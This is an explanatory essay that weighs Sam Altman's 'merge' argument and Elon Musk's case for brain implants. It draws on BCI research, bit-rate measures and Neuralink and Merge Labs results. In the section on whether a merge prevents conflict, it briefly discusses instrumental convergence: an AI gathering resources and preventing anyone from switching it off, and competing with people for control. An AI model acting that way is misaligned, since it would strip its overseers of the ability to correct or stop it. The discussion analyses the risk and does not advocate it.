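# Sam Altman's "The Merge" and Elon Musk's argument for linking human brains to AI

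## What merging with AI means and how a brain-computer interface works

Merging with AI is the idea that people should join their own intelligence to that of machines. Its two best-known advocates, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, propose it as a way for people to respond if machines become more intelligent than they are. In his 2017 blog post *The Merge*, Altman argued that the merge had already begun and was probably the best outcome available. He described it as a gradual process that could happen through electrodes in the brain or simply through close dependence on software. Musk calls his version symbiosis, meaning that a brain and an AI system are linked closely enough to work as one. He argues that implants of the kind his company Neuralink makes could let people keep pace with AI.

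Musk and Altman founded OpenAI, the laboratory that later made ChatGPT, with several others in December 2015. Musk left its board in 2018 and later started a competitor, xAI. Altman runs OpenAI and has co-founded a brain-interface company of his own, Merge Labs. He came to the subject out of worry. In his two blog posts of early 2015, *Machine Intelligence, Parts 1 & 2*, he treated superhuman machine intelligence as a threat that called for regulation, though he guessed it was probably still decades away.

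The AI he worried about is usually called superintelligence. The Independent's *What is superintelligence?* quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defines it as a system that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". The control problem is how to keep AI acting as people intend once it is more capable than they are. When OpenAI launched, much of the public discussion was about who would get to use a superintelligence and whether that person might be a villain. Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) replied that it would be cause for celebration if even a villain could control the first superintelligence, because nobody had shown that anyone could.

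### Earlier proposals

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) hoped that human brains and computers would soon be "coupled together very tightly". He took the word symbiosis from biology, where it describes pairs such as the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. He based part of his case on a record he kept of his own working hours in 1957, which showed that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think by finding, converting and plotting data. He argued that a machine could do this work while people set the goals, framed the hypotheses and judged the results. The coupling he had in mind required shared computers, larger memories, and better programming languages and equipment for input and output, but no surgery.

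Licklider also called people "noisy, narrow-band devices", which is close to Musk's later complaint about slow human output. He expected the partnership to be temporary, conceding that it was entirely possible machines would one day outdo the brain at most kinds of thinking. He tentatively allowed 15 years of partnership before then, but added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500".

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) predicted that technology would produce greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and he worried about what would follow. He called this event the Singularity, a point beyond which existing ways of predicting human affairs would stop working. Vinge built on the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 argument that a machine better than any person at every intellectual task would also be better at designing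 machines. It could therefore design an even better machine, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Vinge saw several routes to this point. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent on their own, or large networks might do so together with their users. Biologists might improve the human brain, or the interface between person and computer might become so close that the user counted as superhumanly intelligent. He called work on networks and interfaces "intelligence amplification" and thought it would be easier than pure AI because the hardest development problems are already solved in humans. He had also hoped it would be safer, but admitted that he could not show this. That doubt matters more than his predicted dates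 for anyone who proposes merging as a safety measure. One of his reviewers pointed out that amplifying individuals would create a sinister elite, and Vinge himself suspected that a mind built from scratch might be gentler than one shaped by millions of years of deadly competition.

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who works at Google, popularised the idea of merging with AI in a 2005 book and returned to it in a 2024 sequel. In *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, he expects AI to reach human level by 2029. He predicts that in the late 2030s robots the size of red blood cells will enter the brain through its capillaries and wirelessly link its top layer to artificial neurons in the cloud, and that by 2045 human intelligence will have expanded a millionfold. In Science Friday's *'The Singularity Is Nearer,' Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he compared this with what people already do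 on their phones, which he finds a little slow because of the typing. He bases most of his predictions on a graph of computing power per dollar, which has climbed exponentially since 1939. The graph is good evidence about the price of computing, but it doesn't show when a robot could pass through a capillary and make working contact with neurons. In an older interview with WNYC Studios, Kurzweil said the non-biological part of the hybrid would come to predominate, which leaves open what purpose the biological part would still serve.

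### From neurons to a cursor

Existing devices are much more modest. A brain-computer interface (BCI) records brain activity and turns it into commands or words for a computer; some also send signals into the brain. *Speech motor cortex enables BCI cursor control and click* (Singer-Clark, Hou and colleagues, 2025) describes work with T15, a 45-year-old man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells that control the muscles. ALS had paralysed all four of his limbs, but the motor cortex, the part of the brain that issues commands for movement, can keep producing those commands when the body no longer carries them out.

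Surgeons placed four small grids of 64 electrodes each in T15's motor cortex. When a neuron near an electrode fires, the voltage there jumps for about a thousandth of a second. The system sampled each electrode 30,000 times a second, counted the jumps that crossed a threshold, and measured the strength of the signal in the relevant frequency band. It updated both measurements every 10 milliseconds, producing 512 numbers from the 256 electrodes each time.

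Software called a decoder has to learn which patterns in those numbers go with which intended movements. To train it, the researchers put eight targets in a ring on a screen and lit them up one at a time. At first the computer moved the cursor to each target by itself, while T15 attempted a movement as if he were steering. The program treated the direction of the target as the direction he intended, and used linear regression to find the weights that best turned the 512 numbers into that direction. It recalculated the weights every two or three seconds. After 25 seconds the predictions were good enough for the program to start reducing its help, and after 34 seconds T15 had full control. He hit his first target unaided 40 seconds into his first use of a cursor BCI.

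The decoder itself is one line of arithmetic:

$$v_t = \alpha\, v_{t-1} + (1-\alpha)\,\beta\, D f_t$$

Here $f_t$ is the latest batch of 512 numbers, $D$ is the table of learned weights, and $v_t$ is the velocity of the cursor. The gain $\beta$ sets how fast the cursor moves. The constant $\alpha$, which was 0.9 or slightly more, carries most of the previous velocity into the new one, so the cursor moves more smoothly but changes direction more slowly. A second decoder detected a different attempted movement, such as closing the right hand, and produced a click. In later tests T15 selected the correct square in 93 per cent of 1,263 trials. He also used the system to browse Netflix on his own computer.

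The decoder was trained on attempts to move, and it has no access to T15's opinions or plans. He often described his method as "intuition", or as having to use the Force from *Star Wars*. Speech BCIs similarly decode the attempted movements of speaking. They convey language much faster than a cursor does, but are less suited to general computer use. Cursor control also shares the motor cortex with other activities, such as speech. When T15 had to say a word while steering, his typical time to reach a target rose from about 3.5 seconds to 4.5.

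Brain-computer interfaces can also write to the brain, which means stimulating neurons so that they fire. So far this has been used for sensation and therapy. A 2022 overview by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) describes research on robotic limbs that give their users a sense of touch. *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead* (Alexander, 2026) reports on a stroke patient whose implant, made by the company Cortec, stimulates the brain to help movement recover and also lets the patient control a computer. Neither device conveys facts or ideas to the brain. Vinge anticipated the difficulty in 1993. He thought that tapping into the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second into the brain, but that adding a fast channel on top of the ones the brain already has would be vastly harder. Just sticking a grid of receivers into the brain, he wrote, "certainly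 won't do it".

BCIs also differ in where the sensors sit. GAO's *Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2024) uses the term for both implants and devices worn on the head, most of which pick up electrical activity through the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG). A cap avoids surgery but picks up a faint, blurred signal. Pandarinath, Nuyujukian and colleagues (2017), in *High performance communication by people with paralysis using an intracortical brain-computer interface*, surveyed earlier EEG studies of people with motor impairments and found none above 0.6 bits per second. Their own three participants, who had electrodes inside the cortex, averaged between 1.4 and 3.7 bits per second. Placing electrodes there means opening the skull, with risks that include bleeding, infection and seizures. People with paralysis may well accept these risks. In one survey that Pandarinath and colleagues cite,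 52 per cent of respondents with high spinal injuries said they would be likely to adopt a wireless implant, compared with 39 per cent for a cap with wires.

In March 2026, China approved Neuracle's brain implant, NEO, for clinical use, the first approval of its kind in the world, according to *2026 marks critical turning point for BCI technology* (Chu, 2026). In the United States, Neuralink has permission for a pivotal trial in ALS patients, according to a November report, *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (Dent, 2026).

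### Bits per second

Musk's argument depends on bandwidth, the amount of information a channel carries per second. Information is measured in bits. One bit is enough to pick between two equally likely options, two bits among four, and ten bits among 1,024. In general, picking one of $N$ equally likely targets conveys $\log_2 N$ bits, so each selection on a screen of 36 squares conveys a little over five bits.

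Researchers usually measure cursor control with a grid of squares. One square lights up at random, the user steers to it and selects it, and another lights up at once. The score is

$$B = \frac{\log_2(N-1) \times (\text{correct} - \text{wrong})}{t}$$

where $N$ is the number of targets and $t$ the time in seconds. Pandarinath and colleagues give the same formula in slightly different letters, with a floor of zero. They subtract the wrong selections because each one costs a correct one to repair, just as a typist has to press backspace. The $N-1$ fits the same picture, since if one key has to be the backspace, only the others can carry the message.

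Suppose a screen has 1,025 targets, and a user makes 50 correct selections and 2 wrong ones in 60 seconds. Then $\log_2(1{,}024)$ is 10, the net number of selections is 48, and the rate is 10 × 48 / 60 = 8 bits per second.

For comparison, the best participant in the 2017 study averaged 3.7 bits per second on a grid of 36 squares. In a separate typing test he managed about 39 correct characters a minute, or 8 words, where able-bodied people typing on a phone manage 12 to 19. On a denser grid of 81 squares his rate rose to 4.16. Working backwards through the formula, that is a net correct selection every 1.5 seconds, against every 1.4 seconds on the coarser grid. He was slightly slower and scored higher, because each selection among more squares counts for more. A bit rate without the size of the grid is therefore hard to interpret. (Vinge's example of a *low* rate for a brain link, one that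 would still be of great use to stroke patients, was 100 bits per second.)

The result also depends on the formula. *Real-world evaluation of deep learning decoders for motor imagery EEG-based BCIs* uses another common formula, which estimates how much information gets through despite errors, without assuming that the user corrects them. For the worked example it gives 8.1 bits per second, nearly the same result. But if half of the selections were wrong, the grid formula would give zero, while the other would still give 4 bits per selection. Zero seems to be the more accurate measure for someone trying to write a message.

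Both formulas leave out delay, so a system could score well even if every cursor movement arrived a second late, which would make steering miserable. Paradromics, an implant company, argues that a bit rate should always be reported with the delay between neural activity and decoded action, and its own benchmark does this. The preprint *SONIC* reports more than 200 bits per second at a delay of 56 milliseconds. That figure is not comparable with the ones above because the sheep in the study were not choosing anything. The researchers played them rapid sequences of tones and decoded from the auditory cortex which tones they had heard, so the figure describes how much the electrodes can pick up.

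Information rates also leave out effort and the time spent getting the system ready. Pandarinath and colleagues recalibrated before each set of two-minute tests and say they were measuring peak performance. That is a fair thing to measure, but it will overstate the usual performance of any device that drifts over an afternoon. *Bottlenecks to clinical translation of direct brain-computer interfaces* goes further, arguing that information rates tend to displace more useful measures, such as how long a task takes or how well a patient copes with daily life.

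## Altman's argument that the merge has begun and is the best outcome

Altman published *The Merge* in December 2017, when OpenAI was two years old. The post is only about a page long and mixes observation with prediction, but its argument comes down to five premises and two conclusions:

1. Software already steers people. Phones tell them what to do, social media feeds determine how they feel, and search engines decide what they think.
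2. People and algorithms shape each other. The algorithms affect people, people improve the algorithms and build more computing power, and the algorithms help to design better chips. The merge has therefore begun.
3. Superhuman AI will arrive unless humanity destroys itself first, because scientific advances eventually happen if the laws of physics allow them.
4. If two species both want to be dominant, they will come into conflict, since only one can be.
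5. One team whose members all care about each other's well-being is better than two competing species. A merge is therefore probably the best outcome.

Altman guessed that the alternative to merging was for humanity to be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main software and is then no longer needed. Most guesses he heard in Silicon Valley for the date of the merge fell between 2025 and 2075. He thought it would probably come sooner than most people expected, because computer hardware and the number of people working on AI were both growing exponentially.

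Altman was gloomier about the early stages of the merge than his conclusion suggests. He wrote that he was "extremely addicted to the internet" until he made a real effort to resist it. In a footnote, he predicted that "attention hacking" would be this generation's sugar epidemic and added that he was angry and unhappy more often than before. His evidence that the best outcome was under way was therefore a technology he was trying to get away from. He left some room for this by writing that people still had to figure out what a "successful merge" looks like, and he ended by calling for worldwide coordination.

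Altman's call for coordination seems to conflict with his remark that the process "probably cannot be stopped". The two are compatible if coordination would only influence how the merge happens. By September 2026, OpenAI had gone further and was urging a slower AI race, as Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

### Whether influence counts as merging

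In a reply on his website the same month, Alex Hudson argued that the merge had not begun. He said that using technology, or deferring to it, was not a sign of a merge. A laser measures a gap more easily than a tape does, and many adults trust a calculator with sums they could not do by hand, but he considered both just tools. If tool use counted, he wrote, the merge would already have started in crows. He also thought many of the troubles people blame on social media had been building for a long time.

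Altman's second premise gives him a fair answer. A feed records what keeps each user scrolling and adjusts accordingly, whereas a laser measure works the same way for everyone. The user's relationship with a feed is therefore closer than ordinary tool use, but it also involves the company that runs the feed. The algorithms, in Altman's words, "optimize for what their creators tell them to optimize for", and the company may want something quite different from what its users want.

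Altman later made much the same point in *The Gentle Singularity*, a June 2025 blog post, where he called social media feeds an example of misaligned AI. He wrote that they are very good at identifying a person's short-term preferences, but exploit something in the brain that overrides the long-term ones. In 2017 he had used feeds as evidence that the merge had begun. Both claims can be true, but if they are, the merge began with software that works against its users, which fits poorly with his idea of a team whose members care about each other.

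Hudson suggested looking for technical progress made without people, such as software that discovers new materials or optimises itself to run faster on the same hardware, and machines that design their own manufacturing methods. In 2017 he could say that AI had little to offer in writing software and that mathematics was advancing at its usual pace, but neither is true now. Altman wrote in 2025 that coding would "never be the same", and *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) describes major breakthroughs in mathematics and reasoning. Yet Hudson's signs would show that machines are advancing without people, which sounds more like being overtaken than merging. Hudson saw this difficulty in Altman's version, which he wrote "assumes the machines will want to bring us with them".

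### Whether a merge would prevent a conflict

The premise about two species applies only if an AI system wants to be dominant, and Altman's post gives no reason to expect that one will. He had left out this condition a year earlier. In a 2016 New Yorker interview, quoted in Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions*, he said that any version of the future without a merge would have conflict: "we enslave the AI or it enslaves us". But intelligence and the wish to rule are separate, even if they often occur together in people. Chess programs, for example, have outplayed every human for years with no sign of wanting to rule.

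Instrumental convergence, a well-known argument in AI safety, can fill part of the gap. Almost any ambitious goal is easier to reach with more money, more computing power and nobody able to switch the system off. An AI system could therefore compete with people for control without valuing control for its own sake. How likely this is depends on the goals its developers give it and how much freedom they allow it, so the argument shows only that conflict is a serious possibility.

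People could also give control to AI voluntarily. According to Mills, some employees of Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, believe that humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems and in many cases should. Supporters of this view argue by analogy with self-driving cars that it makes sense for people to drive much less once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers. Castro (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Altman's argument does not account for a voluntary handover, which would leave AI dominant without any conflict.

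Even if a conflict is coming, it is not clear that a merge would prevent it. Humans belong to one species and still fight wars with each other. According to The Nation (2026), Google co-founder Larry Page also imagines people merging with AI, but he expects many kinds of intelligence to compete for resources afterwards, with the best one winning. Altman's version stays peaceful because every member of the team cares about the others, but implanting an electrode doesn't create that concern. Developers would have to build it into the AI. If they can, an AI system that stays separate from people should also be safe, so the merge would add little protection. Otherwise, people would be connecting their brains to something that doesn't care about them. A merge would also do nothing about a second superintelligence that another company had built to work alone.

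Altman's best reply would probably be that concern for others comes in degrees, and that mutual dependence can make up for some of the concern that is missing. If AI systems learned continually from people and could get little done without them, neither side would gain much by turning on the other, even if the AI's goals were slightly wrong. A gradual merge would also give people many chances to notice and correct mistakes. This is a reasonable case for merging slowly, but it holds only as long as the AI needs people. AI agents are reducing that need by carrying out many-step computer tasks from a short instruction, and companies sell them as a way to free the user to do something else.

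### Friendship with a chatbot

As an alternative to electrodes, Altman suggested that "we could all just become really close friends with a chatbot". Truthdig doubts that this friendship would be a merge and thinks he really means uploading, in which people become digital minds like the AI. Altman did tell the New Yorker that he would love to have his brain uploaded, but he called this the "full-on-crazy version", so he evidently had milder ones in mind. Friendship with a chatbot is the mildest version and the only one that researchers can already test on large numbers of people.

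*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI had 981 people use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They assigned each participant to one of nine groups. A third of the participants typed, a third spoke to a chatbot with a neutral voice, and a third spoke to one with a more expressive and emotionally engaging voice. Within each third, some participants could talk about anything, some received a personal topic each day (such as what they were most grateful for), and some received an impersonal one.

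On average, participants ended the month very slightly less lonely than they started, but they also socialised slightly less with other people. Every group had a chatbot, so there was no comparison group to show whether the chatbot caused either change. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the time of year might explain both.

The differences between light and heavy users are more relevant to Altman's idea. People who spent more time with the chatbot each day finished the month lonelier, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on it, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. The effects were small, with a coefficient on daily time of 0.03 for loneliness (on a four-point scale) and 0.10 for dependence (on a five-point scale). At equal amounts of use, voice chatbots were associated with less loneliness and dependence than text, but this advantage faded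 among heavy users. Personal conversations were associated with slightly more loneliness than open-ended ones, but less dependence.

The researchers randomised the voice and the topic, but participants chose how long to talk. A bad month might have made someone both lonelier and more inclined to chat. The trial is also a weak test of close friendship. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the minimum, and even the heaviest user averaged under 28. Most had never used a companion chatbot, and the model was GPT-4o, which OpenAI has long since surpassed. Four of the eleven authors worked at OpenAI, though the results are hardly favourable to its product.

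The trial gives a reason to doubt that more closeness means a better merge, since the people closest to their chatbots were doing somewhat worse, though it doesn't show that befriending a chatbot makes people lonely. In this kind of dependence, the person also depends on the chatbot but the chatbot doesn't depend on the person, which is a problem for the reply about mutual dependence. Altman wrote in 2025 that people are "hard-wired to care about other people" and don't care very much about machines. He counted this as an advantage people have over AI, but it is hard to reconcile with a team in which everyone cares about everyone else.

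### How Altman's view has changed

In *The Gentle Singularity* Altman still believed in the merge, but he no longer presented it as the way to survive. In 2016 the alternative had been enslavement. Now he wrote that "the merge happens slowly" and that it would feel "impressive but manageable". After some future breakthrough in brain-computer interfaces, at least some people would probably decide to "plug in", while many others would go on living in much the same way. Plugging in is a real choice only if people who never do it can live safely beside a superintelligence, and in that case nobody needs to merge for safety.

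The same post's plan for reaching a good future does not include brain links, which leaves the merge optional. The plan is to solve the alignment problem first, so that AI systems reliably act on what people want over the long term, and then to make superintelligence cheap and widely available. This order is more sensible than the one in *The Merge* because it deals with the AI's goals before anyone relies on the AI.

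Altman wants something modest for himself. At a press dinner in August 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Bets on Mind-Reading Tech*, he said he "would definitely not sew something to my brain". He wanted to "think something and have ChatGPT respond to it", and added that maybe he wanted the device to be "read-only". Such a device would let him enter prompts silently and possibly very fast, but he would still read or hear the replies in the ordinary way.

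Two months later, Altman was interviewed on the podcast Conversations with Tyler. According to the episode summary, *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), accidental persuasion by AI worried him more than a deliberate takeover. This worry applies the first premise of *The Merge* to chatbots instead of feeds, and by now he plainly regarded such influence as a danger.

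In August 2026 Altman told the podcaster David Senra that "the right approach is for people to deeply control the future" and that "society and the model will evolve together", as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears* (2026). That November, as executives argued over whether people should hand decisions to AI, he said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Mills reports this as a rebuke to the view held by some at Anthropic, which Altman, as a competitor, has commercial reasons to criticize. He has kept the idea that people and AI evolve together since 2017, when he wrote that "our phones control us". He now adds that people should be in control, but he has not explained how a closer link to AI would give them that control.

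### Merge Labs

Altman's brain-interface company, Merge Labs, announced itself publicly on 15 January 2026 with $252 million from investors, according to Bloomberg's *Altman’s Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026). OpenAI was one of the investors. In *OpenAI Invests in Sam Altman’s Brain Computer Interface Startup Merge Labs*, Bellan cites a source who said that OpenAI made the largest single investment and that the deal valued the company at $850 million.

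Altman therefore runs the investor, OpenAI, and co-founded the company it invested in, Merge Labs. In its announcement, *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), OpenAI lists him as a co-founder "in a personal capacity" and promises to work with Merge Labs on AI models for its research. It does not give the size of its investment or explain whether he had any part in the decision. As a co-founder, he presumably stands to gain if OpenAI's money and models make Merge Labs more valuable. Bloomberg describes investors who expect AI to become so advanced that people will be willing, "and perhaps compelled", to augment their brains. OpenAI would then have a broader conflict of interest, because it would be selling the AI that creates this pressure while owning part of a company that sells the augmentation.

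Merge Labs wants to reach far more neurons than an implant such as Neuralink's can, with much less surgery. Electrodes detect only nearby neurons. Ultrasound can travel many centimetres into the brain, and the company hopes to combine it with engineered proteins that make neural activity easier to detect. Three of the founders are scientists who helped develop such methods: Mikhail Shapiro, a professor at Caltech, and Tyson Aflalo and Sumner Norman, who had co-founded Forest Neurotech, a non-profit that built ultrasound brain interfaces. They explained their plans in Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans And Machines*.

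Existing ultrasound methods detect neural activity indirectly, through changes in blood flow. Mineault (2026), in *Functional ultrasound imaging from scratch*, explains that a probe sends sound waves into the brain and picks up the echoes from red blood cells. When neurons fire, they use energy, and nearby blood vessels widen to bring in more blood. The moving blood cells change the fine texture of the image, so a computer can work out where the flow has increased. Scanning is fast because sound travels through tissue at about 1,500 metres a second, which means it takes a fifteen-thousandth of a second to go five centimetres down and back. The images can show details about a tenth of a millimetre across.

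The blood is much slower. Zhang (2026), a review of the field, reports that images can be taken every 200 to 500 milliseconds, but the effective time resolution is only one to two seconds because the blood takes that long to respond, so a faster scanner would not help. The decoder that moved T15's cursor took in new measurements every 10 milliseconds, or 100 to 200 times in that period. A delay of one to two seconds would make a cursor uncomfortable to steer. Someone asking ChatGPT a question might not mind the wait, but the slow response also blurs together events that happen close in time, and a sentence contains many such events.

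The proteins, which Norman calls "molecular reporters", are meant to solve this problem. They would attach to neurons and change the echo according to each cell's activity, so the ultrasound measurement would no longer depend on the blood's delayed response. Merge Labs has not explained how it would get the proteins into the brain. Core Memory presumes that it would use gene therapy, and notes that no current gene therapy could spread widely enough and that an adult dose would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Zhang adds that the safety of long-term ultrasound exposure is still unclear.

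The skull is another obstacle, because ultrasound does not easily penetrate it. The first Merge Labs device might sit just outside the brain's protective membrane, which would still require surgery, and a fully external version might come later. Other groups are trying to get through the bone. The company Aleph published a detailed three-dimensional image of the blood vessels in a living person's brain, taken through the intact skull, in *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026). This is real progress on the hardware, but imaging blood vessels is still far from decoding thoughts. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘The pieces are finally in place’* that Bridge Neurotech raised $13.5 million in October 2026 to try to read the brain with ultrasound and without surgery.

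Merge Labs does not appear to have published any results since its launch. Alex Blania, another co-founder, told Core Memory that the work would "probably take many years". But Altman wrote in 2025 that humanity was "close to building digital superintelligence". If both are right, superintelligence will arrive well before the brain link, and people will have to use it through the phones and chatbots they already have.

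## Musk's argument that faster brain links will let people keep pace with AI

Musk also starts from the phone, but he thinks people are far too slow at putting information into it. He told the Code Conference in 2016 that "we're already cyborgs" because phones and the internet give people superhuman powers. *Elon Musk thinks we should insert ‘neural laces’ into our brains* (Furness, 2016) reports his concern that people can take in a great deal but can only type and talk so fast. Musk proposed adding a digital layer above the cortex, the thinking and planning part of the brain. The layer would work with the cortex much as the cortex works with the limbic system, the older structures that he associates with appetites. He made the same case to Altman in a filmed interview that September.

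In Dubai in 2017, Musk said that computers can process a trillion bits per second and people only about 10, and that a fast link to the brain "maybe solves the control problem and the usefulness problem", according to ITPro's *Elon Musk*. In 2018 he added a political motive, telling Axios that symbiosis would spread intelligence so that governments and large corporations did not have a monopoly on it. Axios' *Elon Musk* also records his fear that people would otherwise end up like gorillas, confined to small corners of the Earth. At Neuralink's public launch in 2019, he argued that even a benign AI would leave people behind, but that a fast enough link would let them "go along for the ride".

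Musk gave the fullest version of this argument in August 2024, in a conversation published as Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*. He said an AI system that communicates at terabits per second would get bored waiting for a person to produce a few words, and that "it's like talking to a tree". Someone might want to make a plant happy but have little idea how, because the plant communicates so little. He argued that faster human output would therefore help AI learn what people collectively want. He had earlier suggested that this might solve the control problem, but now said only that it might help and that he wouldn't claim it was a panacea.

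Musk also offered a reason for AI to keep people around, as they could be its "source of will". He reasoned that the cortex is much smarter than the limbic system but spends most of its effort trying to satisfy it, so AI might try to satisfy both. This fits oddly with his argument about speed, because the limbic system in his picture doesn't keep pace with the cortex. It is the source of wants, while the smarter cortex does the planning.

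As evidence that human output is slow, Musk said that people average less than one bit per second over a day, because a day has 86,400 seconds and nobody communicates 86,400 tokens (the words and pieces of words that language models process) in that time. A token usually carries more than one bit, so the reasoning is loose, but the result is about right. At five bits a word, a figure explained below, a person would have to speak or type 17,280 words a day to average one bit per second. That takes less than two hours at an ordinary speaking pace. People mostly aren't speaking or typing for the rest of the day, which is strange if they have more to say than they can get out.

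### Forecasts and results

In the same conversation, Musk forecast that Neuralink's users would reach 100 bits per second, then 1,000, and "maybe" a megabit (a million bits) per second in five years. In the transcript, he says that the first patient, Noland Arbaugh, had achieved "a bit per second", twice the world record. Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* describes this as puzzling, because a participant in the 2017 study by Pandarinath and colleagues had already reached 3.7. Musk probably said "eight bits", since ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?* puts Arbaugh's early peak at around 8, about twice the 2017 participant's best of 4.16.

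By July 2024 Arbaugh had reached 9.51 bits per second with only 15 per cent of his electrodes active. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reports that in January 2026, when Neuralink had 21 participants, one of them, Nick, passed 10 bits per second in his first week. That is a superb result for a paralysed man, since able-bodied people using a mouse typically manage 8 to 10, but it is only slightly better than Arbaugh's. To reach a megabit per second by August 2029, the rate would have to double about every two months from now on. Musk promised a new implant in 2026 with three times the capability, and even if he meant three times the bit rate, that would be about 30 bits per second.

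A megabit per second also makes little sense as a score on the test that produced the other figures. Each correct selection on a grid of 1,025 squares is worth 10 bits, so a user would need to make 100,000 selections a second. The extra bits would have to be something other than deliberate choices, perhaps the concepts that Musk says people now have to compress into syllables. But he conceded that this compression may be useful, since it forces people to work out what matters most. He expected people with a faster link to become "far more verbose", just as a trivial phone app now takes up several megabytes.

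Neuralink's best result for language came on 28 October 2026. A participant with ALS in its speech trial, VOICE, produced 75 words a minute in the first week of use. The system chose from a vocabulary of 125,000 words and got 5.8 per cent of them wrong, or about one in 17. To convert this into bits, one needs to know how much information a word carries. Zheng and Meister (introduced properly below) take a word as five characters and English as carrying about one bit per character. That is far less than the number of keys on a keyboard would suggest, because readers can usually guess what comes next. The rate is then

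$$\frac{75 \text{ words} \times 5 \text{ characters} \times 1 \text{ bit}}{60 \text{ seconds}} \approx 6 \text{ bits per second}$$

The same conversion works for other ways of producing words:

| Method | Words per minute | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Neuralink, typing with imagined finger movements (January 2026) | 40 | 3.3 |
| Neuralink, speech (October 2026) | 75 | 6.3 |
| Advanced typist | 120 | 10.0 |
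| Neuralink's stated goal for speech | 140 | 11.7 |
| Comfortable narration in English | 160 | 13.3 |

The speech implant is much faster than Nick's cursor for writing a sentence, even though the cursor has the higher bit rate, at 10 bits per second. Targets in a cursor test are random, so every selection counts in full, whereas the conversion of English to bits discounts everything a reader could have guessed.

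These are medical results. Six bits per second is a large gain for someone who can no longer speak, but a healthy person with the same implant could communicate faster by talking. Even Neuralink's goal of 140 words a minute is slightly slower than ordinary narration. The speech figure of 75 words a minute comes from a single participant. 江流川 (2026) points out in *让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名* (roughly, "Musk, who is helping ALS patients speak, is not yet in first place") that Neuralink has published no full paper and has not explained whether 75 was an average or a peak, or whether the participant was reading set sentences. A team at the University of California, San Francisco, reached 78 words a minute in 2023.

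In some ways, the results from a man with ALS are more impressive. He has used a speech and cursor implant from the University of California, Davis, at home for almost two years. He averaged only 56 words a minute, but did so over more than 3,800 hours and 183,060 sentences. According to Nature Asia, 92 per cent of the sentences were rated at least mostly correct.

### Whether the limit is in the fingers or the brain

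Musk's diagnosis has some support. *Living Together* (2017) compares how much people and computers can compute with how much they can communicate. A desktop computer performs about 10 billion operations a second and can send about a billion bits a second, a ratio of 10. Simulating a human brain might take a billion billion operations a second, while a person communicates at perhaps 100 bits a second, a ratio of about $10^{16}$. On these figures, a person has the computing power of a supercomputer but a very slow connection. The comparison does not show how much of the brain's work would be worth sending, though, and most of it might be routine upkeep.

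Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, argue that a better brain link would hardly help. They estimate that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second, while the senses gather at least a billion bits per second. Their measure counts only differences that matter to the task, such as which key a typist hits, but not how hard. By this measure, an advanced typist produces 10 bits per second. Typists slow down sharply when copying random characters, even though they press the same keys, which suggests that their fingers don't limit their normal speed.

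The best evidence comes from blindfolded speedcubing, which separates perception from movement. A competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. The cube has about $2^{65}$ possible arrangements, so identifying one means taking in about 65 bits. One record holder looked at the cube for about 5.5 seconds, taking in roughly 12 bits per second. Competitors also tend to spend about as long looking as solving. If slow hands were the main problem, solving should take far longer. Memory champions take in information at similar rates, from about 5 bits per second for binary digits to 18 for a shuffled deck of cards.

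Meister applied this to Musk in Scientific American's *The Unbelievable Slowness of Thinking*. He said that someone with a direct link to a computer could communicate with it no faster than by telephone. He and Zheng call the feeling that one's mind holds far more than one can express "the Musk illusion". They compare it with vision, in which a whole scene seems sharp because the eyes can turn to any part of it, although people can barely make out anything away from the centre of their gaze. Similarly, people can easily mistake being able to think about any of a thousand things next for thinking about all of them at once.

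Nick Bostrom had made a similar argument about input in chapter 2 of *Superintelligence* (2014). The eye already sends the brain about 10 million bits per second, and a large part of the brain is devoted to interpreting them. Making sense of the data is the slow part, so sending more would do little unless engineers also upgraded the parts of the brain that interpret it. Those parts make up most of the brain, and replacing them would amount to building an artificial general intelligence. Musk's own listening habits fit this quite well. He told Fridman that he plays podcasts at 1.5 times normal speed, or at double speed if he is paying attention. People can evidently take in speech somewhat faster than others produce it, but only by a factor of two, and Musk hopes for a factor of at least a thousand.

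In *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second* (2025), Sauerbrei and Pruszynski object that the figure of 10 leaves out the fast and largely unconscious control of the body. A person catching a stumble makes many fine corrections that a typing test would not measure. The objection seems right about the brain, and it matters for anyone building a robotic arm. It is less useful to Musk's argument, because people don't need to send AI information about their balance.

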